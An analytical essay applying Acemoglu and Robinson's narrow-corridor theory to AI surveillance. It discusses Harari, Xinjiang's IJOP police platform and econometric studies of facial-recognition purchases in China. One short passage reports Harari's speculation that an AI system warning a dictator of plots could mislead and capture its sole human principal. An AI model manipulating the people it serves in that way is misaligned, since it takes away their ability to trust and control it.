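# AI surveillance and the despotic Leviathan: does AI tip the balance between state and society towards state control?

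## The theory of 2019: state power, social power and liberty

The narrow corridor is a theory of how political liberty arises and why it so rarely lasts. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and James Robinson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, set it out in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They argue that people are free only where a capable state faces a society organised well enough to control it. Most of their cases are historical, from ancient Athens to imperial China, but the theory can also frame the newer question of whether artificial intelligence (AI) strengthens the state faster than society can respond. The relevant uses of AI are facial recognition, mass data analysis and predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crime or unrest will occur, or who will take part, so that police can act first.

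Acemoglu and Robinson define liberty as the absence of dominance, an idea they take from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A person lives under dominance when someone else can harm them at will, whether or not the harm ever comes. Pettit's examples include the employee who is afraid to complain and the debtor who depends on the moneylender's goodwill. A government can therefore destroy liberty without arresting many people, as long as everyone knows that it could.

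Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that people with no common power over them would live in a war of all against all, and that any state strong enough to end the war was better than none. Acemoglu and Robinson agree that people need a state, but not that any strong state will do. They name three kinds of state after Hobbes's sea monster. An Absent Leviathan is too weak to enforce laws, settle conflicts or provide services. Their modern example is Lebanon, which had not held a census since 1932 because its religious communities feared how a stronger state might use one. A Despotic Leviathan is a capable state that gives society no say in how it uses its power, as in China under the Communist Party. A Shackled Leviathan is a capable state that society monitors, contests and controls, and the standard examples are the United States and Britain.

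Acemoglu and Robinson define a despotic state as one that answers to nobody outside itself, and they treat repression as a symptom: China's government sends people to camps because it can, and "it can because it is despotic". The American state, they write, also has a huge amount of information about its citizens, but they class it as shackled because voters throw politicians out, officials face review and people protest when the government oversteps. In national security, however, they argue that American state power has grown in ways that nobody properly monitors. On this theory, whether a camera network is despotic depends on whether the people under the cameras can still control those who run them.

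### The corridor and the Red Queen

The core of the book is a figure with the power of society on the horizontal axis and the power of the state on the vertical axis. The power of society is the ability of ordinary people to organise, act on their norms and take part in politics, even against repression. The power of the state is the capacity of state institutions, and of the elites who control them, to carry out their aims. Most premodern societies start near the bottom left, with little of either. Some move towards the lower right, where society is strong and the Leviathan is absent, while others move up the left-hand side into despotism. The corridor is the narrow band rising diagonally between these two paths, and it covers the range of balances within which a shackled Leviathan and liberty can last. It does not reach the bottom left corner, because both sides need some rudimentary institutions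 before either can hold the other in check.

Outside the corridor, whichever side is stronger tends to grow stronger still. Where society starts out stronger, people fear that they will be unable to control any concentration of power, so they bring down anyone who begins to acquire it, and the state weakens further. Where the state starts out stronger, society cannot restrain it, and rulers try to keep it that way by breaking up whatever might challenge them. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why China grew rich without becoming a democracy, contrary to many commentators' predictions. In their account, a country on the despotic path does not move towards the corridor simply because time passes. They don't consider its path inevitable, however, since leaders and new coalitions sometimes move a country from one path to another.

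Inside the corridor, state and society can both gain power because they compete, and each must keep growing stronger to hold the balance. The theory's name for this is the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. The first example is Athens. In 594 BCE the magistrate Solon ended debt bondage, which brought poorer men back into the citizens' assembly, and he also created officials to enforce the law. After 508 BCE Cleisthenes built a tax system and a bureaucracy, and gave citizens a yearly chance to banish a politician who had become too powerful for ten years. Citizens banished only fifteen people in about 180 years, but politicians still faced the threat.

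The mechanism depends on trust as well as competition. People who trust that they can control the state will let it do more and will tell it the truth. In an interview with *Prospect*, *James Robinson: everywhere people are interested in liberty*, Robinson contrasted the newer theory with the pair's earlier book, *Why Nations Fail*, which made it sound as though a country that had switched to good institutions was "all set". In the newer theory, any country can leave the corridor if society slackens, the state pulls ahead, or the contest turns into one where each side tries to destroy the other.

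### The contest model

The book argues through cases, and *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) turns its argument into a game between an elite that controls the state and a civil society. The elite has a stock of state capacity, *s*, and society has a stock of its own capacity to organise and act together, *x*, each ranging from 0 to 1. In each period both players choose how much to invest, and both stocks wear out at a rate δ, so a player who invests nothing loses capacity.

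The cost of investing rises with the amount invested. Below a certain threshold (γₛ for the elite, γₓ for society) there is an extra cost, which is larger the lower the stock. This is because starting out costs more than expanding later. A first tax service has to train, pay and supervise its staff, and a first national protest movement needs associations that do not yet exist.

The two players then fight over the country's income, which the simplest version of the model fixes at 1, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if

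*s* ≥ *x* + σ

where σ is a random draw that stands for luck. Draws near zero are the most likely, and luck favours neither side. One more unit of capacity raises a player's chance of winning by *h*(*s* − *x*), the height of the bell-shaped curve of luck at the current gap. That height is the same for both players. It is greatest when they are level and small when they are far apart, just as an extra hour of training matters most to a runner in a close race. Society's capacity therefore grows whenever

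*h*(*s* − *x*) > *c*′ₓ(δ) + max(γₓ − *x*, 0)

The left side is the improvement in society's odds from a little more capacity. The right side is the marginal cost of investing just enough to replace the capacity that wears out, plus an extra cost if society has fallen below its threshold. The elite faces the same condition with its own costs.

Three long-run outcomes are stable. If the elite and society start out fairly even, both keep investing until *s* and *x* reach 1. This is the paper's inclusive state and the book's Shackled Leviathan. If the elite starts well ahead, society gives up and *x* falls to 0, while *s* settles somewhere between γₛ and 1, and the state is despotic. If society starts well ahead, the roles are reversed, so *s* falls to 0 and the state is weak, or absent in the book's terms.

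The despotic elite stops building state capacity before it reaches 1 because it has no rival left to defeat, so the model implies that inclusive states end up more capable. The paper's historical evidence for this is thin. Acemoglu and Robinson put tax revenue in 1860 at about 10 per cent of national income in Switzerland, their inclusive case, against 5 per cent in despotic Prussia. But they found no cantonal tax figures for the period, so they inferred the Swiss total partly from the ratio of local to federal taxes a century later.

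Another result casts some doubt on predictions of permanent despotism. When the state and society both care enough about the distant future, the despotic and weak outcomes disappear and every starting point leads to the inclusive state. Acemoglu and Robinson think impatience is more realistic, since ruling families die out and wars destroy states. That is plausible for early modern princes, but less obviously so for a ruling party that plans decades ahead.

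### Where surveillance would enter

The model has no term for surveillance, but surveillance could enter it in several ways. The simplest is as a sudden jump in *s*. Acemoglu and Robinson analyze such a jump, using military technology as an example, and find that its effect depends on where a country starts. The same jump can lift a weak state into the inclusive region, push an inclusive one into the despotic region, or leave the long-run outcome unchanged. They interpret European history this way, arguing that the pressure of war drew the Swiss cantons into a confederation, tipped Prussia into despotism and left Montenegro's clans without a state.

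Automated monitoring could also lower the cost of each addition to state capacity. Society's costs rise if organisers have to assume that the police read their messages, and its existing power depreciates faster if the police arrest organisers. (The paper uses one depreciation rate, δ, for both players but notes that separate rates would be easy to allow.) Police who learn of a protest the day before would win contests they might otherwise lose, in effect tilting σ towards the elite. These changes are more serious than a single jump in *s* because they last and shift the boundaries of the corridor, so a country could end up outside it without any dramatic event. Technology can also lower society's costs, for example through phones that film the police and cheap group messaging.

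In the book, Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the limits of despotic states largely to a lack of information. Officials cannot control corruption or measure the economy unless people report truthfully, and people who do not trust the state withhold information. In 2007 Li Keqiang, later China's premier, called the country's output figures "man-made and unreliable". A technology that collects information without anybody's cooperation would ease that limit and weaken one of the theory's reasons for expecting shackled states to outperform despotic ones.

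### A toy example: entrenchment and exit

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the logic and is not Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Suppose a country is inside the corridor when the power of state and society differs by at most 2 points. Both sides gain 1 point per period inside the corridor, while outside it the stronger side gains 1 and the weaker loses 1. The state starts with 5 points and society with 4, and surveillance then gives the state 2 more.

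| Case | Start (state–society) | After the change | One period later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surveillance | 5–4 | 5–4 | 6–5 |
| State gains 2 | 5–4 | 7–4 | 8–3 |
| State gains 2, society gains 1 | 5–4 | 7–5 | 8–6 |
| Already despotic, no surveillance | 7–3 | 7–3 | 8–2 |
| Already despotic, state gains 2 | 7–3 | 9–3 | 10–2 |

In the second row, the gap widens to 3 and the country leaves the corridor. In the third, the state gains the same amount but society also gains 1, so the gap stays at 2 and both keep growing. The outcome depends on how much the state gains relative to society, so we can learn little from a count of cameras alone. Timing also matters. If society's extra point arrives one period late, the score goes from 8–3 to 8–4, which is still outside the corridor, because getting back from 8–3 takes 3 points.

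The second row shows exit, in which a society inside the corridor leaves it, here towards despotism. The last row shows entrenchment, in which a state already outside the corridor on the despotic side becomes harder to dislodge. The country in that row was moving away from the corridor anyway, but surveillance made it harder to return, raising the number of points society needs to get back inside from 2 at 7–3 to 4 at 9–3.

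Evidence for entrenchment is therefore not evidence for exit. Showing entrenchment requires only evidence that surveillance helps a despotic state against a society that is already losing. Showing exit also requires knowing how close a free society was to the edge of the corridor and how much its own power grew over the same period. A country that began at 5–5 would stay in the corridor after the same 2-point gain.

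### One society or many?

Society has a single score in the example and is a single player in the formal model. In *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive* (2021), a review of the book, Avinash Dixit praised its sweep but wanted more attention to what happens within the state and within society, as well as between them. In *State-in-Society 2.0* (2021), the political scientist Yuhua Wang objected to treating state and society as separate competitors, because officials' interests vary with their social ties and local notables often do the state's work. Wang also thought the book oversimplified China's history by portraying the state as dominant without a break since the Qin dynasty.

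Acemoglu and Robinson anticipated part of this criticism. In the book, they concede that ignoring conflicts within society is "a huge simplification", but argue that their definitions of strength and weakness take such conflicts into account. On this view, a divided society would score lower. Their 2022 paper, published after both reviews, still treats the state and society as single players.

The reply does not fit two of the book's cases. Lebanon's communities distrust one another so deeply that they can hardly act together, yet the book places the country where society is more powerful than the state. India's castes also divide society against itself, but there the book describes society as powerless. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as Lebanese communities running their own services and some having their own armed forces. But society's score seems to follow from what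 is already known about the state. Similarly, the formal paper offers tax revenue as a measure of state capacity but no comparable measure of society's capacity.

This is a practical difficulty in applying the theory to surveillance, because governments rarely watch everyone equally. A system aimed at one minority may crush that group's ability to organise while leaving the majority's untouched, or even winning the majority's approval. A single measure of social power would hide these differences between groups. Anyone testing the argument has to specify beforehand whose organisation counts as social power, and measure it separately from state power.

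## 2018 to 2024: Harari and Acemoglu on AI and dictatorship, and the case of Xinjiang

The year before *The Narrow Corridor* came out, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI might end the advantage democracies had held over dictatorships. His essay for *The Atlantic*, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari 2018), attributed the success of liberal democracy in the 20th century to "unique technological conditions that may prove ephemeral". Acemoglu and Robinson discussed the essay on the first page of their book. Over the next five years Acemoglu came closer to Harari's view of dictatorships, but he still held that the technology itself does not make the outcome inevitable.

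### Harari's argument

Harari treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates both in one place. In the 20th century, no central office could process all the information it needed fast enough to make good decisions. Harari argues that this is partly why the Soviet Union made far worse decisions than the United States and why its economy lagged behind.

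Machine learning, he argues, could turn this handicap into an advantage, because computers can centrally process information that no ministry could, and their predictions improve with more data. A database holding all the information about a billion people, he writes, will produce much better algorithms than one that respects privacy and holds partial information on a million. He adds that a government that ordered everyone to have their DNA sequenced and hand over their medical records would gain a large advantage in medical research.

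The same data would let a government watch people with little manpower. Harari's main example is the West Bank, where Israeli forces monitor phone calls, Facebook posts and travel between cities, and algorithms pick out possible threats. He thinks this is why so few soldiers can control about 2.5 million Palestinians. He also imagines North Koreans wearing bracelets that record their blood pressure and brain activity as they look at a picture of Kim Jong Un.

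Finally, AI may make workers less necessary. Ordinary people once gained political power from their importance to the economy, and Harari expects that they may lose that power as their work becomes less important. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, this would reduce society's power even without state surveillance.

Harari writes that AI "may" swing the advantage to dictatorships, and he calls for rules on who owns data and for ways to keep dispersed processing more efficient than centralised processing. But his essay does not separate two claims that need different evidence: that AI will help dictators govern well, and that it will help them stay in power. In October 2017, by Harari's account, Israeli forces arrested a Palestinian labourer because Facebook's software had mistranslated his "Good morning" as "Hurt them". The arrest resulted from a failure of information processing, but it did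 the security forces very little harm and may well have strengthened their control by teaching other people to be careful about what they posted.

Harari's own best example of what AI can do also fits poorly with the claim about governing well. In 2017 Google's program AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish 8, which could draw on centuries of human experience. AlphaZero had taught itself in four hours by playing against itself, without learning from human games, yet it won 28 and drew the rest. The side with more human data lost, although chess has fixed rules that let a computer generate all the games it needs, and a government cannot do the same with a society.

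### When people lie to the data collector

A more damaging objection is that fear and censorship corrupt a dictator's data. The statistics of a simple survey show why a bigger database may not help. If a government asks *n* people whether they oppose it, and a share *p* say yes, then

expected squared error = bias² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

If the government asks more people, *n* grows and the second term, sampling error, shrinks, but the first term, the error from people giving false answers, stays the same.

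Suppose 30 per cent of a country opposes its ruler and a third of those opponents hide it. The government will find 20 per cent opposition, which is 10 points too low, whether it asks a million people or a billion. An anonymous poll of 1,000 people who answered honestly would typically miss by about 1.4 points.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made the political version of this argument in *Spirals of Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022). They warned that autocrats would trust algorithms trained on data that their own repression had distorted, and so would become more confident in their mistakes. Elections and a free press give democratic governments bad news whether they want it or not. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts described the underlying difficulty in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023). In an earlier experiment, they had trained the same kind of language model on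 Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and on Chinese-language Wikipedia. The Baidu Baike model placed "democracy" closer to words such as "chaos", while the Wikipedia model placed it closer to words such as "stability". This is good evidence that censorship affects what a model learns, but the experiment did not measure whether a government that relied on such a model would make worse decisions.

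Acemoglu made a related point about China, without mentioning AI, in *China's Economy Is Rotting from the Head* (2022). He wrote that, as in all autocracies, "no independent experts or domestic media will speak up" about the damage Xi Jinping was doing to science and the economy. An AI model trained on Chinese reports would therefore have no such criticism to learn from.

Some data, however, does not depend on what frightened people say. A phone reveals its owner's location and a meter records electricity use, whatever the owner thinks of the government. People can change their habits once they know what looks suspicious, but that is harder than giving a false answer, and a population that changes its habits out of fear is already under control. The objection therefore seems strong against the claim that AI will help dictators govern well, but much weaker against the claim that it will help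 them stay in power, because police who detain the wrong people can still frighten everyone else.

Harari moved some way towards the critics. In 2018 he thought AI was dangerous because it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". He abandoned that assumption in *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks. He still thought AI could make centralised rule more workable, but he put more weight on self-correction, which more information does not supply. By self-correction he meant the courts, elections, scientific criticism and free press through which a society finds its mistakes.

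He also described two dangers that AI poses to dictators. A regime that rules by terror cannot terrorise a chatbot, which may repeat forbidden facts or take a constitution's promise of free speech literally. And a dictator who depends on an algorithm for warnings of plots may end up under its influence. An algorithm could capture a dictatorship more easily than a democracy because it would need to mislead only one person. Both dangers are plausible, but in the second case society would still have no say in how the state used its power.

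### The reply in *The Narrow Corridor*

Acemoglu and Robinson begin their first chapter with three predictions by other writers. Francis Fukuyama expected in 1989 that all countries would converge on American-style institutions. The journalist Robert Kaplan predicted spreading anarchy in 1994, and Harari "digital dictatorships" in 2018. Acemoglu and Robinson allow that the Chinese state's growing control over the internet, the media and ordinary life might point towards Harari's future. But by the end of the chapter they reject all three predictions as general forecasts. They think each outcome is possible somewhere, but consider "diversity, rather than convergence" to be the norm.

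This follows from the theory, in which the effect of any shock depends on the balance between state and society at the time. It is a good answer to the view that AI must have the same political effect everywhere, but it doesn't answer Harari's argument about information, because the chapter does not examine whether machine learning would give a despotic state the information it lacks.

The chapter's evidence of Chinese repression mostly concerns older methods. During the Great Leap Forward, party officials enforced grain seizures by beating people and controlling the communal kitchens. In 2012 about 350 camps for "re-education through labour" held some 160,000 people. In 2013 Xi praised the "Fengqiao experience", a campaign of the 1960s in which neighbours watched, reported and re-educated one another. By Acemoglu and Robinson's definition, China was despotic long before its police had facial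 recognition, so anything AI has added since is evidence about whether AI entrenches despotism.

### What the Xinjiang system did

The most detailed case is Xinjiang, a region in north-western China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Since late 2016 the government has subjected them to mass detention and political indoctrination. The best account of the software involved is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019). It analyses a phone app that police and other officials used to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), one of the region's main surveillance systems.

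Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineer it. The investigators learned from its screens and source code what officials had to collect and whom they had to investigate. The investigators had no password and did not connect to the central servers, so they could not see how the central system weighed the evidence against each person.

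Officials collected much of the data on forms. They recorded the colour of a person's car and their height to the centimetre, and linked these details to the person's national identity number. On home visits they asked whether people owned exercise equipment and how they kept in touch with relatives abroad. The system also collected data automatically, by tracking phones, identity cards and vehicles and by monitoring electricity use and petrol stations. SecurityWeek, drawing on earlier work by Human Rights Watch, also lists facial-recognition cameras, devices that pick up wifi signals, police checkpoints and bank records as sources.

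The table lists some things that officials or the system treated as suspicious. The right-hand column is an inference about the simplest method that would have been enough.

| Trigger | Simplest way to detect it |
|---|---|
| Using a phone registered to someone else | Compare two records |
| Using more electricity than "normal" | Set a threshold |
| Leaving one's registered area without permission | Compare location with police records |
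| Using any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp | Check the phone against a list |
| Being related to someone with a new phone number | Link family and phone records |
| Avoiding the front door or the neighbours | Have somebody watch |

When the system flagged someone, it prompted officials to investigate. It also listed people for officials to consider detaining. Some people went to prison or a political education camp, and detainees had no right to a lawyer. Others faced house arrest or bans on leaving their area, entering public places or going abroad. Checkpoints helped enforce these limits.

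A leaked police bulletin in the *China Cables*, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, covers one week of June 2017 in southern Xinjiang. The IJOP produced 24,412 names that week. The authorities sent 15,683 of those people to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

The IJOP is better described as a system for directing police labour, with some AI in it, than as an AI that ran a police state. The state-owned military contractor behind it, China Electronics Technology Group, announced in 2016 that it would build a big-data program to predict terrorism from everyday behaviour. Recognising faces at a checkpoint certainly takes machine learning, and the central servers may have used more of it. But the triggers in the table need only a database, a few fixed rules and many officials. People also conducted the interviews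 and decided whom to detain.

Directing labour was itself a gain for the state. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks and let their superiors keep track of them, which makes it harder for subordinates to shirk. This monitoring probably also made the data worse. Official documents declared that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken", so officials had far more reason to report a suspect than to clear one. Human Rights Watch concluded that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours had no clear relationship to terrorism. The system seems to predict violence poorly, but it gave the state control over where millions of people could go.

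Human Rights Watch also compares these controls with those of the Mao era, when police could detain anyone found outside the place where they were registered. Market reforms after 1979 made most such controls obsolete, because the economy needed workers who could move. The Xinjiang system brought back much of the old control but applied it selectively, holding some people in place while letting others travel to work. This selectivity may be the most important thing the technology added, because it made repression less damaging to the economy.

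Police elsewhere in China were planning or using similar basic designs, but Xinjiang's authorities went furthest, and they were acting against a minority with no courts, press or independent organisations to defend it. The case shows how thoroughly a despotic state can use such tools on people already unable to resist, but not what they would do where people can sue, publish and vote.

### Social credit is something else

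China's "social credit system" is separate from the IJOP and has no single national score for every citizen, although popular accounts often merge the two systems and describe such a score. The State Council's 2014 plan called for a loose set of projects to make businesses, officials and individuals keep their obligations, and much of the work concerns companies. The best-known penalty is for people who defy court orders to pay their debts. The courts blacklist them, and they can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets until they comply.

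Some local governments have tried points schemes, including the city of Rongcheng in Shandong province, which started its residents at 1,000 points. Sesame Credit, a separate commercial product from the payments company Ant, gave users a score that could win them benefits such as rentals without a deposit. The blacklists can be harsh and hard to get off, but they mostly list people who have broken a particular rule. The police in Xinjiang used a different system, and the performance scores that Human Rights Watch found in its app rated officials.

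### Acemoglu on AI and China

Acemoglu's early remarks on China were about growth and innovation. In October 2019 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, that the state's control over society had in many ways become stronger under Xi, even as the economy grew. He doubted that a despotic state could lead the world in AI and other technologies by spending heavily, because radical innovation needs free experimentation. His forecast was "not a complete failure, but it's not going to be a huge success".

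That question is still open. The political scientist Jennifer Lind has since argued that China "reinvented tyranny" in a form that leaves room for innovation, but a reviewer in China Books Review (2026) wondered whether China was simply perfecting surveillance and social control. The answer matters less to the argument about surveillance than it seems, because fairly ordinary software was enough for the police in Xinjiang.

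In an interview with the Harvard Political Review in mid-2020, Acemoglu mentioned Xinjiang only in passing, as a place with "nothing to defend whatever rights individuals have". He added that global connections spread the demand for liberty but also help authoritarian states control the internet.

Acemoglu addressed AI directly in *Harms of AI* (2021), warning that companies and governments were using it to gain power over workers and citizens. He acknowledged that no evidence showed conclusively that the harms were "imminent or substantial". He also argued that the harms were "not inherent to the nature of AI technologies" and that regulation could redirect research.

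*Power and Progress* (2023), by Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson, extends this view to a thousand years of technology. They argue that societies choose which technologies to develop and that elites have often chosen for everyone else. Acemoglu applied the point to AI on the Democracy Paradox podcast in May 2023. He described a model in which a few geniuses design machines that collect everyone's data and make better decisions for them, and called it "fundamentally anti-democratic". Harari had worried that centralised decisions might become better than dispersed ones. Acemoglu's objection implies that people would lose something by having no part in those decisions, even if the decisions were better.

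He finally connected AI to the theory of the corridor in his foreword to the *2024 Atlas*, edited by Negrea, Lemoine and Campomanes (2024), a collection of essays from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The Atlantic Council dates the foreword to 26 February 2024. The Brenthurst Foundation reprinted it that October as the text of a speech, under a heading that begins *Nobel Laureate*, which makes the argument look eight months newer than it is. Some online summaries wrongly credit the argument to the 2019 book.

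In the foreword, Acemoglu describes two processes. Societies inside the corridor are losing democracy and freedom, while despotic states outside it have become "more adept at defending their nondemocratic regimes". He attributes the second process to China's rise, to AI and related technologies, and to the weakness of democracies. The foreword gives only brief support for this claim that despotic states are becoming entrenched. Acemoglu writes that autocratic regimes use AI "increasingly skillfully" against discontent, and cites research on China by Martin Beraja, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and colleagues, so his claim depends on the quality of that research.

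He explains the troubles of democracies differently. He says they have lost public trust mainly by failing to deliver shared prosperity, good public services and honest government, and he adds that AI is distorting political debate. He doesn't argue that surveillance is pushing them out of the corridor. He finds AI's current trajectory worrying but repeats that it "could be developed in less repressive ways".

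Acemoglu's latest book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?: Remaking a Politics of Shared Prosperity*, came out on 11 August 2026, according to IWB Blog's *Could AI Help Remake Liberal Democracy* (2026). It is mainly about why democracies lost support and how they might recover it, so it develops his account of their decline and appears to leave his claim about despotic states as it stood in 2024. He also still maintains that technological progress is a political choice. A commentary from the European Center for Populism Studies on his dispute with *The Economist* lists this view among the things his critics most object to.

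## Since 2021: tests of the argument on data from China

The research on China that Acemoglu cited in 2024 is by a group of economists who tested whether AI and dictatorship strengthen each other. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether facial recognition helps the Chinese state suppress unrest, and whether the state's demand for control leads companies to produce more AI. Because China was already despotic, all the evidence from inside the country concerns whether AI entrenches despotism, not whether it can make a freer country despotic.

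### Police purchases after unrest

The economists measured unrest using GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. They found 9,267 local events of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. They took data on purchases from about 3 million government procurement contracts signed between 2013 and 2019, and matched these to 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI. The companies had won about 28,000 contracts from police and other public security agencies. In one contract, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial-recognition system that would cover at least 30 million people.

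The economists then followed each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on the paper's summary figures, that is about 18 more events followed by 0.7 more contracts. The average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter, so a rise of 18 is a serious outbreak. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, and the increase faded after one quarter, so the police seem to have been reacting to events.

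This pattern does not prove that unrest leads police to buy more software, because a fast-growing city might have both more disputes and more money for police technology. The economists therefore used weather, which affects unrest but gives the police no other reason to buy facial recognition software. A thunderstorm, for example, may keep people at home on a day when protests break out elsewhere. If purchases also rise with the part of unrest that weather predicts, then unrest is probably the cause.

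They used a statistical procedure to find which combinations of 18 weather measures best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted little, and most of the useful combinations also included whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. This method gave a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38, but the procedure divides the data at random, and those figures come from a single division. Across 100 random divisions the median was 0.24, which is close to the simpler estimate and probably a better guide. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the finding that police buy AI in response to unrest is the best supported in the paper.

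The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Harari had predicted that AI would let governments watch people with less manpower, and these hiring changes are some evidence of that on a small scale.

### Whether the technology suppresses unrest

Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison would make the technology look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose police already had more AI. Their equation is

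unrest = *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*W* + *b*₃(*W* × *A*) + controls

where *W* is how far the weather favours unrest and *A* is the stock of AI that the local police had bought by the previous quarter. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the baseline estimate, *b*₂ is 0.92 and *b*₃ is −0.23, so the effect of one standard deviation of favourable weather is

0.92 − 0.23*A*

Good protest weather raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations when the stock of AI is average (*A* = 0), and by 0.69, a quarter less, when the stock is one standard deviation higher (*A* = 1). In the contest model, such weather would be good luck for society, and police AI reduces what society gains from it.

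The table repeats the calculation for other purchases.

| What the prefecture had bought | Effect of weather, average stock | Effect of weather, stock one standard deviation higher | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police AI | 0.92 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Police AI together with cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 | 62% |
| AI for other public agencies | 0.94 | 0.89 | 5% |

Cameras without AI did not suppress unrest effectively. This makes sense if the police gain more from identifying people by their faces than from collecting footage they don't have time to watch.

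The last row is a placebo test for the possibility that well-run cities buy more technology of every kind and also have fewer protests. If that explained the result, AI bought by hospitals, schools and state banks should also seem to reduce unrest, but its effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The economists also checked whether past unrest, police hiring or local leaders' hopes of promotion explained the result, and found no sign that they did.

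In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja said the result suggests that the technology "is effective in chilling unrest". The statistical evidence for this is weaker than for the finding about purchases. The baseline estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it reaches the 5 per cent level with full controls. The baseline's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from practically no effect to about a halving. This imprecision also weakens the placebo test, because the estimates for police AI and other agencies' AI differ by 0.18, while the police estimate alone has a margin of error of about 0.23. Although the weather was random, each prefecture chose how much AI to buy, so police who bought more may have been better at preventing protest in ways the checks missed.

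The estimates also show smaller surges of unrest rather than a generally quieter country. In average weather, a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI had only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, and with full controls the difference was indistinguishable from zero. That comparison may understate the effect, since places prone to unrest buy more AI. Even so, the evidence that AI suppresses unrest depends almost entirely on how prefectures respond to weather that favours it.

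Measurement is also a problem, because GDELT counts what the news reports, and police who are good at identifying protesters may also be good at keeping protests out of the news. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest, and that counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, are very similar. But only about a quarter of the events are protests. The rest are demands and threats, such as boycott threats. The results look similar for all three, which is reassuring about censorship but odd if weather affects unrest mainly by keeping people indoors.

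The number of contracts is an imperfect measure of use, because a system covering 30 million people counts as one contract, and so does a system that the police never switch on. A fall in protests also doesn't show that people are content, since someone who stays at home for fear of cameras may be as angry as before. But as long as the fear lasts, that anger matters little to whether surveillance entrenches the regime.

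The economists do not believe that China's stability comes mainly from AI, or at least not "yet". One of them, Yang (2024), has since argued in *China: Autocracy 2.0* that the Communist Party has relied largely on people's economic hopes to align their interests with its own. For example, nearly 90 per cent of city dwellers owned property by 2015, and property owners have good reason to want stability.

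### Critics of the all-seeing state

The economists have published their data, but no independent replication of the suppression result seems to have appeared. The most relevant criticism is more general. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that because dissidents are so rare, a government searching for them faces a problem that better software cannot remove. Suppose ten people in a million are real threats and a system is 99 per cent accurate. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Investigating everyone flagged wastes police time and makes enemies, while raising the threshold means missing real opponents. People also learn which behaviour gets flagged and avoid it.

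The arithmetic is right, but it counts more against predictive policing than against facial recognition. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify people whom the state already has on file, which is all police need to find out who attended yesterday's protest.

Their examples of failure are harder to dismiss. In November 2022, two years after the data in *AI-tocracy* end, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper against the covid lockdowns. Surveillance did not stop them, although the authorities later detained or pressured some of them. In January 2026, protests took place in all 31 of Iran's provinces despite the country's cameras, and the government survived by killing people on a huge scale. The weather test compares prefectures within the same quarter, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a whole country shares a grievance. Cameras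 that deter a few hundred people from joining a local protest may be of little use against a crowd too large to punish.

Surveillance might even encourage protest. In Nandong's theoretical model, in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, surveillance can create a climate of fear because citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more. But it can also give citizens an opportunity to coordinate if they have access to public information.

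### Targeted repression in place of public spending

Even where surveillance prevents no protests, it may change how a dictatorship treats people who don't organise them. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) considers a government that cannot tell its radical opponents, who might organise a protest, from moderates, who might join one. Arresting everybody would be expensive and might provoke a revolt, so the government buys off the moderates with benefits that everyone receives, such as welfare. Once surveillance lets it identify the radicals, it can arrest them and spend less on benefits for everyone else.

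Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme that China's central government began to fund in 2001. Counties completed their systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties with a finished system with changes in those without one yet. Where the system was complete, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists. They also provided less welfare, agricultural investment and other public goods.

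Officials may have built the system first where they expected trouble, and Xu used several statistical methods to allow for that. Some of the extra security spending may have paid for running the system, but that would not explain the arrests. A bigger limitation for the argument about AI is that the Golden Shield consisted mostly of population databases, identity tracking, internet monitoring and, later, street cameras. Facial recognition came late, and, as in Xinjiang, fairly ordinary software seems to have been enough.

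If Xu is right, people in a despotic state lose both the ability to protest and the concessions that their rulers made because the rulers did not know whom to fear. The loss of concessions is an important form of entrenchment, and a count of protests would not measure it.

### From police contracts to new software

The other half of *AI-tocracy* studies firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these firms produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The likelihood that a firm would start exporting also tripled, compared with firms that won contracts from other public agencies in places with similar unrest.

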